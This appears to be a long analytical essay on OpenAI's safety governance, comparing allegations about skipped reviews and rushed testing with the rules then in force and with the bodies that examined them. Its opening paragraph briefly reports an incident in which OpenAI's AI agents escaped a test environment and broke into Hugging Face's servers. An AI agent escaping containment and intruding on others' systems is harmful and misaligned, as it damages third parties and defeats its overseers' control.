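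In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, six days to examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

#### The researchers' account

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They argued that if OpenAI could suddenly dismiss people for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, everyone else there would have to guess what was allowed.

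Each of them also described what the company had told them, and the reasons differed. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) collected their posts:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reasons a pretext.
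- Wang wrote that the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work, she explained, and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations about working with outside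 experts and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

Wang's explanation partly supports OpenAI, since opening an executive's email has nothing to do with METR. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about how serious opening the email was. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors, all of whom support whistleblowers, wrote that Wang had opened one email by accident and reported it within minutes. If that is right, dismissal looks harsh, but OpenAI says there was more than one violation.

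OpenAI has not published its evidence. It may be protecting the researchers' privacy, its own secrets or its position in a possible lawsuit. METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment to NPR. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to guard.

An adjudicator could apply the written policy of January 2026, whereas the critics of GPT-4o had no written rule to rely on. But the policy bans "unauthorized" disclosure, and Korbak's job was to talk to METR. An investigator would have to find out what his managers had authorised, compare it with his messages, and check whether OpenAI had dismissed other employees for similar conduct. If OpenAI had usually tolerated such conduct, that would support Balesni's claim of a pretext. The company would have a strong case if the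 messages contained diagrams of its systems that METR had no need to see.

At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a new model paused until there was independent oversight, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The representatives had no power to decide whether the dismissals were fair.

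### How far secrecy is justified

Bullock commented on the dismissals before the three researchers had given their account, and he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. But he knew of no law that protects disclosure to outside safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one.

There is a good case for his view. Anyone can set up a safety organisation, and a private group may have weak security, ties to a competitor or no legal duty to keep secrets. If the law protected every disclosure to such groups, an employee could hand over the design of a model and call it a safety concern. OpenAI (2026) justifies its ban on revealing trade secrets partly by the technology's importance for national security. Someone who stole the weights of a powerful model could run it without the company's safeguards, so it would be dangerous for a thief to learn how OpenAI protects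 the weights.

An agency with legal authority may not understand what it receives. A state attorney general's office can read a contract, but it may not be able to tell whether a week was long enough to test whether a model could help with biological weapons. METR could probably judge that much better, but an American employee who goes to METR without permission has no protection. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws that included whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

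A government could avoid much of the problem by approving particular expert organisations, requiring them to keep what they learn secret, and protecting only disclosures to them. This would weaken Bullock's objection, because employees could not choose just any private group. Companies already let evaluators see confidential material under agreed terms, so they evidently accept that some outsiders can keep a secret, but currently the company chooses the outsiders and decides what they see.

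Secrecy is much easier to justify for some records than for others. A map of OpenAI's servers could help a thief, and detailed biology test results could help someone trying to build a weapon. The date the Deployment Safety Board approved GPT-4 would help neither, and by 2024 it could hardly have helped a competitor. An inspector could read the approval record at OpenAI's offices, leave it there, and tell the public only whether approval came before or after Microsoft's first user in India.

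## Finding the standard: the written promises that applied at the time

Each claim has to be measured against the text that applied on its date, because OpenAI's rules changed over the period the claims cover, December 2022 to April 2025. The company began with unpublished rules it shared with Microsoft, then published a framework, which it later rewrote. For example, a record of the Deployment Safety Board's approvals could show that Microsoft gave users in India access to GPT-4 too early, but only if a rule in force that day required approval first.

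### The safety board's unpublished rules

The public knows the board's rules from two short descriptions in the statements that OpenAI and Microsoft prepared for the British government's AI safety summit in 2023. Both descriptions were written about ten months after the India test.

OpenAI wrote that the board approved any decision by either company to deploy a model above a capability threshold. Microsoft wrote that the review came before a first release or "downstream deployment". For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how they had looked for, measured and dealt with risks. Microsoft said it also ran its own safety review of each product afterwards.

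Neither company stated the thresholds, named the board's members or explained what would happen if one partner went ahead alone. Neither appears to have published the rules.

The descriptions still make the India claim fairly strong. OpenAI identified GPT-4 as the first model that needed approval, so it clearly met the threshold. It is less clear whether a limited trial counted as deployment. Adding GPT-4 to Bing sounds like downstream deployment, and in December 2023 OpenAI defined deployment broadly, as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". That would cover a trial on real users, but the definition came a year after the test and in a different document. Microsoft could answer that it regarded a small trial as part of testing, since it listed gradual release among its safety measures for Bing. Deciding between these readings would require the rules as they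 stood in 2022.

The missing threshold matters more for GPT-4 Turbo, because the model was a cheaper and faster version of one the board had already reviewed. A lawyer could reasonably have asked whether it needed a second review. If Altman did tell Mira Murati that the lawyers had exempted it, outsiders can't tell whether that exemption would have been correct. By her account, the board reviewed the model anyway, so the companies followed the approval rule.

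The board's rules, as described, covered releases, not what Altman told colleagues or directors about approvals. If he misinformed the directors about the three GPT-4 enhancements, the relevant standard is an executive's general legal duty to the organisation he runs.

### Promises to the public in 2018 and 2023

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, was in force throughout. In it, the company promised to put its duty to humanity first and to do the research needed to make artificial general intelligence safe. A critic could cite the Charter against almost any hasty launch, but it includes no procedure for releasing a model, so nobody could use it to decide whether a particular review was required.

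In July 2023 OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, including in biology and cybersecurity, and to publish reports on significant new models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited the promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than any already released, and it listed GPT-4 among the released models. The commitments came too late for the India test, and the promises about particular models would not have covered GPT-4 in any case.

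Whether the commitments covered GPT-4 Turbo depends on whether a cheaper, faster GPT-4 was "more powerful". There is a stronger case that they covered GPT-4o, and OpenAI treated it that way. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the GPT-4o system card among those OpenAI had released since signing. OpenAI seems to have kept the testing promise for GPT-4o, since more than 100 outside red-teamers tested it. The commitments didn't specify how long testing had to last.

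The promises set no deadline for the reports either. In October 2023 OpenAI pointed out that it had published system cards for the image generator DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's vision features before releasing either one in ChatGPT. It published the GPT-4o card twelve weeks after the launch, which departed from its recent practice but didn't break any promise it had made.

### The tests that the first Preparedness Framework required

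OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, about a year after the India test, about six weeks after it announced GPT-4 Turbo, and five months before it launched GPT-4o. The framework therefore came too late for the claims about the India test and GPT-4 Turbo, but it applied to GPT-4o and to most of the testing behind the complaints of April 2025.

The framework covered four categories of risk, each with ratings of low, medium, high and critical. A "high" rating meant roughly the following:

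- **Cybersecurity:** the model could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan.
- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats:** it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training create a known one.
- **Persuasion:** it could produce material as effective as "a country-wide change agent", a term OpenAI did not explain further.
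- **Autonomy:** it could do new, open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself.

OpenAI was to rate each model twice, before and after adding safeguards such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower in every category, and could continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

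The company promised to test each model before, during and after training, often enough to notice any significant change in what the model could do. It would also run new tests whenever there was a major algorithmic breakthrough or a more than twofold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model that also counts better algorithms. To find the worst a model could do, testers would include versions specially trained for the misuse in question. They would then test the model again with its safeguards in place.

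OpenAI gave examples of tests, with "X%" in place of results, and labelled them illustrative, but it did not list the tests a model had to take. It set no minimum number of days, testers or attempts, and no minimum gap between the last result and the launch. Testing GPT-4o for a single week therefore did not in itself break the written promises.

OpenAI would, however, have broken its framework on its own reading if staff were still running a test they needed for one of GPT-4o's ratings when the model launched on 13 May 2024. In February 2025 the company explained that its ratings let it verify that safeguards had reduced risk to an acceptable level "prior to any model release". If staff had the results and were only double-checking them, it is much less clear whether OpenAI broke the framework, because the framework did not say how certain a rating had to be. OpenAI also stated the main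 rule with varying strength, writing in one place that "only" models rated medium or below could be deployed, and in another that it was "aiming" to keep the risk at that level.

### Who had the last word

The preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board of directors. The advisory group judged the evidence and recommended what to do. OpenAI's leaders appointed the group's members and chair, normally for one-year terms. The chair made any final decision on the group's behalf.

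The chief executive, or someone he chose, then decided whether to release the model. OpenAI stated that its leaders could decide without the advisory group, so that the group could not "filibuster" a launch. This weakens one of the more serious complaints about GPT-4o, that the group had little time to review the results. If the rules allowed Altman to release the model without hearing from the group at all, giving it very little time broke no rule, though it may still have been a bad way to use a group of experts.

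The directors could reverse the decision and order a different course. They were also supposed to receive the relevant documents without having to ask. OpenAI added this rule a month after the old board dismissed Altman for a lack of candour. With such a rule in place, not telling the board about something like the India test would have been much harder to defend.

The framework also required OpenAI to document its reports and decisions, so records of the GPT-4o decision should exist for an investigator to examine. It also required independent outsiders to audit OpenAI's evaluations, but it set no date for the first audit and left the timing to the advisory group, the leaders or the board.

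The joint board with Microsoft does not appear in the framework. OpenAI had written two months earlier that the roles of both might change. It is not publicly known whether the joint board reviewed GPT-4o.

### Seoul, and the rewriting of April 2025

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, eight days after the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. OpenAI already had one. By December 2025, twenty companies had made the promise and twelve of them had published their frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Seoul commitments came too late for GPT-4o, but they applied to the later models in the complaints of April 2025.

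OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported that testers had been given days instead of months for their tests. The report probably did not prompt the revision, because OpenAI had said in February that it was working on one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more definite than the first version in some respects. Every covered model must undergo automated tests before release, and staff must report the results to the Safety Advisory Group. For "major" deployments, the company promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for release. Slower work, such as laboratory studies and probing by human experts, happens if the group asks for it, and the framework still sets no minimum testing time.

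Other promises became narrower. OpenAI now arranges outside evaluations only if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". It dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research. One safety researcher reportedly thought GPT-4o deserved a "high" rating for persuasion, which would have barred its release under the first framework. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune described the change as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration.

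OpenAI also changed its 2023 promise to test specially trained versions of its models. In 2025 it promised to test a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and gave extra training as an example of what it might do if it released a model's weights. The Financial Times had just reported that OpenAI had tested specially trained versions only in a limited way, on an older model. If that is right, it is the clearest breach of the framework in any of the published complaints, because the 2023 text required the tests and allowed no exception. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for such training, which is a good reason for choosing one method over another but a weaker one for leaving the tests out.

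OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the day after the new text took effect, so most of the testing took place under the old rules and the release under the new ones. OpenAI gave no instructions for this situation.

### The clause about rivals

The most criticised addition covers what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" in that case.

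The reasoning is about marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what is already there. If a rival sells a model that will help anyone build a biological weapon, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm than before, because people can get that help from the rival. The safeguards still inconvenience honest biologists.

OpenAI set conditions for loosening its own safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change publicly, and it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up.

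The public announcement is a real constraint because it would alert critics and governments. But OpenAI decides whether the other conditions are met, and a rival could reason the same way. If each company only has to stay slightly stricter than the least careful one, they could all loosen their safeguards in turn. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check.

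The clause is narrower than the announcement suggests. As written in the framework, it allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires in one area of risk, and it does not mention dropping tests. Sources alleged that OpenAI hurried its evaluations of GPT-4o because a competitor had an event the next day. The clause did not exist then, and it would not excuse rushing tests for that reason.

### The claims and the rules side by side

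| Claim | Date | Text in force | What it required | Would the alleged facts breach it? | Who could amend or interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman told directors that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements when it had approved one | December 2022 | The safety board's unpublished rules | Approval before deployment | Not through the statement alone. Yes, if the other two needed approval and reached users without it | Presumably OpenAI and Microsoft together |
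| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval | Around December 2022 | The safety board's unpublished rules | Approval before either company deployed the model | Probably, if a limited trial counted as deployment | Presumably OpenAI and Microsoft together |
| Altman told Murati that a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, was exempt from review | Autumn 2023, if it was GPT-4 Turbo | The safety board's unpublished rules, and perhaps the White House commitments | Approval for models above an unknown threshold | No, on Murati's account, because the board reviewed the model | Presumably OpenAI and Microsoft together |
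| OpenAI tested GPT-4o for severe risks in one week | May 2024 | The 2023 framework and the White House commitments | A rating of medium or below with safeguards in place, but no minimum time | Not through speed alone. Probably, if a test needed for a rating was unfinished | OpenAI's leaders, unless the board overruled them |
| OpenAI left out most tests of specially trained versions | Until mid-April 2025 | The 2023 framework | Tests of versions trained for particular kinds of misuse | Yes, if the report is accurate | OpenAI's leaders, unless the board overruled them |
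| Some testers had less than a week with o3 | Spring 2025 | The 2023 framework during most of the testing, the 2025 framework at release | Tests before release, but no minimum time | Not through speed alone | OpenAI's leaders, unless the board overruled them |
| OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card | 14 April 2025 | The 2023 framework and the White House commitments | No public report for each model under the framework. Reports on significant new models under the commitments | Not of the framework. Arguably of the commitments, if GPT-4.1 was "significant" | OpenAI's leaders for the framework. Nobody had authority to rule on the commitments |

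### Flexible rules and disputes about their author

OpenAI had good reasons not to make its rules too rigid in 2023. "We really need to have science", Aleksander Mądry, then its head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). OpenAI called the thresholds in its framework "speculative".

At least one of the 2023 rules turned out badly. OpenAI had planned to check its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. In 2025 it called this approach "flawed" and began to assess each safeguard separately. If a law had fixed the earlier method, testers would have had to keep using it. A minimum testing period might have become outdated just as quickly, as automated tests replaced slower ones.

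A company can also apply a flexible policy against its own interests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its forthcoming model Astra. It reached this conclusion after a few days of test results and published it the next day. This makes it hard to believe that the framework is only for show.

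Outside readers were nevertheless uneasy about how much depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, found the first version better than expected but very vague, and wrote that it "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". The newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the second version clearer but objected that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

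*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) analyses the framework using affordance theory, a way of working out what a thing demands, encourages or merely allows, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A guarantee is a strict standard, and OpenAI does write that it will "require" safeguards for its most capable models. But the framework also lets the chief executive make the final decision and accept any remaining risk, so it does not guarantee mitigation.

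These weaknesses matter most when someone accuses OpenAI of breaking the policy. An employee can report a violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is substantiated. But OpenAI, which wrote the policy, also decides what it means, whether anyone broke it and what should follow. When OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed in 2026 about whether the framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, each could cite its wording in support. Several of the accusations concern Altman, who makes the final decision under the framework unless the directors step in.

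Flexibility alone doesn't explain the problem, because the owner of Millstone had it too. It wrote its own waiting times and in some cases could depart from them without permission. But it had to write down its reasons, and the NRC could read the safety report and decide that the company had not followed it.

An AI company could do much the same. Before it set a launch date, it could give an outside body a list of the tests it planned for that model, the time each should take and the results that would stop the release. OpenAI already does part of this by choosing threshold scores for its automated tests in advance. The company could change the plan for its next model as the science improved. If it dropped a test halfway through, it would have to record why, and someone outside the company could judge whether the reason was good enough.

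## Finding a decision-maker: who was asked to decide, and what they ruled on

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI's directors, a law firm, several government bodies and a federal jury examined how the company was run. Some could demand records and question witnesses under oath. None is known to have ruled on whether Microsoft needed the Deployment Safety Board's approval to test GPT-4 in India, or on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly. Most were answering other questions, such as whether Sam Altman should remain chief executive or whether Elon Musk had sued in time.

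### The directors who dismissed Altman

Nobody had more authority over Altman in 2023 than the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. They could dismiss him and ask the company for any record it held. They had to decide whether they still trusted him to run OpenAI, which depended partly on whether he had told them the truth about safety approvals.

The directors did not investigate Altman openly. Helen Toner later said that many executives had been afraid to come forward about him and that the directors hid their plans because they feared him, Channel Futures reported. On 17 November they dismissed him without hearing his side. Their public statement gave no example of anything untrue he had told them.

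The dismissal lasted four days. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the directors to resign, and Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Altman then returned under a new board. Fortune (2023) reported that Bret Taylor, who had chaired Twitter's board, became chair of the new board and that Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the website Quora, kept his seat.

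The directors had not explained their decision, which made it easy to reject. If they had written that Altman reported three approvals on a certain date, and that the safety board's records showed one, employees could have asked him about the difference. Instead, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details.

The decision might not have held even if the directors had explained it more fully. Many employees held equity in a company that seemed about to collapse, and Microsoft was offering OpenAI's leaders jobs. Unlike the NRC, which can fine a power company without its engineers' consent, OpenAI's directors needed the cooperation of the staff and Microsoft, because there would have been little left to govern without them.

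### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI's executives. It could not compel anyone to talk, but OpenAI wrote that many employees had cooperated.

OpenAI announced the results in March 2024. According to its summary, WilmerHale found that:

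- trust between Altman and the former directors had broken down, and this led to the dismissal
- the directors' public statement had accurately given their reasons
- their decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development
- they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer
- they had been entitled to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal"

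WilmerHale's finding about product safety concerns the directors' motives, so the firm could have reached it without checking whether the safety board had approved anything. The finding is also compatible with Toner's later statement that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes, because a director can stop trusting a chief executive over what he said about a review even if she has no particular worry about the model.

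Scott Bickley, an analyst at the research firm Info-Tech, told CIO Dive that the review had cleared Altman of allegations that he pushed staff to circumvent product safety, but OpenAI's summary contains no such finding. The lawyers may still have reached one, since they examined the issues raised with the former directors and other issues they identified themselves. With 30,000 documents, they could probably have checked how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved.

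Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because OpenAI published the summary but not the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. OpenAI had understandable reasons for keeping the report private, since witnesses may have spoken in confidence and a company that publishes its lawyers' advice can lose the right to keep related advice secret in court. But it then publicly relied on the review to answer its critics, who could not read the report.

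The review was also less independent than a regulator's would have been, although WilmerHale had its own reputation to protect and neither Taylor nor Summers had been a director during the disputed events. The firm's client was a committee of OpenAI's board, which decided what to make public. The committee also had to recommend whether to endorse the rehiring of Altman, who was already back at work. People outside the company have to take the committee's word for what the lawyers found, though this does not show that the lawyers got anything wrong.

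### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

Former and current directors argued over the lessons of the dismissal in The Economist in May 2024. Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote on 26 May that OpenAI had been set up as a bold experiment in putting the public good before profit. They had learned that "even with every advantage", a company's self-governance "will not suffice", and they wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

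Taylor and Summers replied four days later. They cited WilmerHale's finding about product safety and the size of its review, and they disputed the claim that Altman had created "a toxic culture of lying". In six months of working with him, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They also pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee and to OpenAI's voluntary commitments at the White House.

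They had a good answer to Toner's complaint that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. If so, the launch introduced no new model and mattered much less for safety than it seems to in hindsight. But ChatGPT was still a new product, and a director might expect to hear about it from the company.

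The rest of the reply is less relevant to the claims about safety reviews. Taylor and Summers could describe how Altman treated them in 2024, but they were not on the board in December 2022, when he reportedly told the earlier directors about three approvals. He may also have become more careful after his dismissal.

Toner and McCauley were generalising from one failure, to which they had contributed. Mira Murati, who shared some of their doubts about Altman, thought they had handled the dismissal badly. A board that gathered evidence, heard Altman and published its reasons might have prevailed, but it would still have depended on the staff and on Microsoft. The case for an outside regulator is therefore strong even if the directors made avoidable mistakes. Taylor and Summers themselves wrote that OpenAI supported "effective regulation of artificial general intelligence".

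### The Safety and Security Committee

The board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. It gave the committee 90 days to make recommendations, according to Fortune (2024). Altman initially helped lead the committee, which would have made it a poor judge of complaints about his conduct.

Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. D'Angelo was also on OpenAI's board in 2022, so he may know firsthand what Altman told the board about GPT-4.

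The committee has used its power to delay releases. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. He said its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know which models the committee delayed, or why.

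Kolter's testimony is the best available evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can slow the company down. But the committee's main job is to decide whether the next model is ready. It could look into an old complaint about a skipped review, but it has not published a ruling on any of the claims.

The committee may also lack the staff to investigate a claim. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. An investigator would have to read test logs and interview engineers, probably for weeks. If the committee relied on OpenAI's managers for that work, it would have the same problem as the earlier directors, who learned much of what they knew from Altman.

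### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC can subpoena documents and testimony, so it has better access to the facts than any journalist or critic. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the agency had asked OpenAI for internal records while examining whether the company had misled its investors. In July that year, Stephen Kohn's clients asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting to the government.

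The SEC has power over such contracts even at private companies. In September 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The SEC appears to have announced no finding against OpenAI on either question. That is little evidence about the merits, because the SEC often investigates without confirming it and closes cases without explaining why.

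A false statement about a safety review could in principle be securities fraud. The SEC would have to prove that OpenAI knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something that mattered to them. If OpenAI had assured investors in early 2023 that no powerful model reached users before the safety board approved it, the date of Microsoft's test in India would be evidence that the assurance was false. There is no public evidence that OpenAI told investors this.

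Private investors would also usually have to show that the false statement cost them money. OpenAI's value rose greatly after GPT-4, so an investor who did not hear about the India test probably still made a large profit.

OpenAI was moving towards a public share sale in 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A company that sells shares publicly must describe its business and risks in formal filings, which would give the SEC more statements about safety to check. But the agency would be checking whether OpenAI had told investors the truth. If the company disclosed that it tested each model for three days, the SEC would have no reason to decide whether three days was enough.

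### Letters and a hearing in Congress

On 22 July 2024, ten days after The Washington Post reported on the tests of GPT-4o, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices and its treatment of employees. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release.

Jason Kwon answered for the company at the end of the month, describing its safety procedures and repeating its promise to use a fifth of its computing power for safety. He also noted that it had dropped the non-disparagement terms and set up an anonymous hotline. Altman announced around the same time that OpenAI would give the US government's AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. This was a real concession, and the institute did test o1 before its release that autumn, but it did not help anyone decide whether OpenAI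 had tested the previous model properly.

In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also raised the India claim with OpenAI, citing the test in a letter to Altman, TechCrunch reported. Such a letter has no legal force, so the company can answer in general terms or not at all, and the lawmakers can do little more than complain.

A congressional committee can go further because it can subpoena records and question witnesses under oath. On 17 September 2024, Toner, William Saunders and former employees of Google and Meta testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Saunders said OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing. Nobody testified for OpenAI, so the senators could not compare his account with the company's.

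The hearing's purpose was to help Congress write laws. Senators can publish a report and embarrass a company, but they cannot rule that it broke a rule. They could, however, have subpoenaed the safety board's approval records, and publishing the approval date would have resolved much of the dispute about India. Congressional investigators have settled other factual disputes this way.

### The attorneys general of California and Delaware

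Because OpenAI was a charity, two state attorneys general already had authority over part of what its critics alleged. California's attorney general has "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts", including organisations based elsewhere that hold assets in the state, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case, that means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

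Both attorneys general could have asked whether Altman had misled the charity's directors, but the investigation they are known to have carried out was about OpenAI's plan to restructure. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened her review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California told Fortune (2025) that his office had spent a year and a half investigating the original plan and then a revised one.

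A group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI replied the following month, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus. This dispute, too, was about OpenAI's future structure.

The attorneys general had considerable influence over the result. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but gave up the idea after they intervened. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the revised plan, on conditions that included several about safety:

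- When directors of the new corporation decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must give the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
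- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive.
- OpenAI must warn the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and its senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

OpenAI and California also agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve disputes about their agreement. This makes some future complaints much easier to decide. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had refused to approve, California could ask a judge to compare the refusal with the release date, and the judge would not need to know whether the model was dangerous.

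The agreement would be less useful for a complaint like the one about GPT-4o. It sets no minimum testing time, so the committee could approve a model after one week of tests. California could argue that the directors let a rival's launch date outweigh the mission, but it would have to prove what they were thinking. Not For Private Gain noted that neither the committee's written authority nor OpenAI's definition of an action "relating to safety and security" is public.

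Bonta's office also wrote that it was "expressly and solely relying" on information OpenAI had provided, and it kept its right to act if any of that information proved untrue. The agreement lets the office hire experts at OpenAI's expense to review certain corporate transactions, such as a change of control, but it has no similar provision for experts to examine how OpenAI tests its models.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Kolter's testimony the next year about the two delays is evidence that it had. But as of September 2026, the same people sit on both boards, except Kolter. OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence,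 according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

The two attorneys general negotiated these conditions for later releases, so none of them applies to the events of 2022 to 2024. Neither attorney general published a finding about the earlier releases.

### The jury in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit produced more sworn evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews than anything else has. His lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses before and during the trial. But the claims that reached the jury were that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust (a binding promise to use money for a charitable purpose) and unjustly enriched themselves. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them.

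Musk lost because he had waited too long to sue. The law allowed three years to sue over a charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Musk sued in 2024 and said he had discovered the breach in 2022. OpenAI produced evidence that he had known about its change of structure by 2021. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that both claims were too late.

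The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, The Decoder reported. They did not have to consider whether Microsoft had helped with a breach or whether, as OpenAI argued in its defence, Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. He was right that the jury had not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. But there are good reasons for time limits, since memories fade and a company needs to know when its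 past decisions are safe from challenge.

The finding on timing has little to do with the safety claims. It was that Musk waited too long to sue after learning that OpenAI had built a large business inside a charity. The three GPT-4 enhancements, the test in India and Altman's conversation with Murati about the lawyers all date from December 2022 or later, less than two years before he sued.

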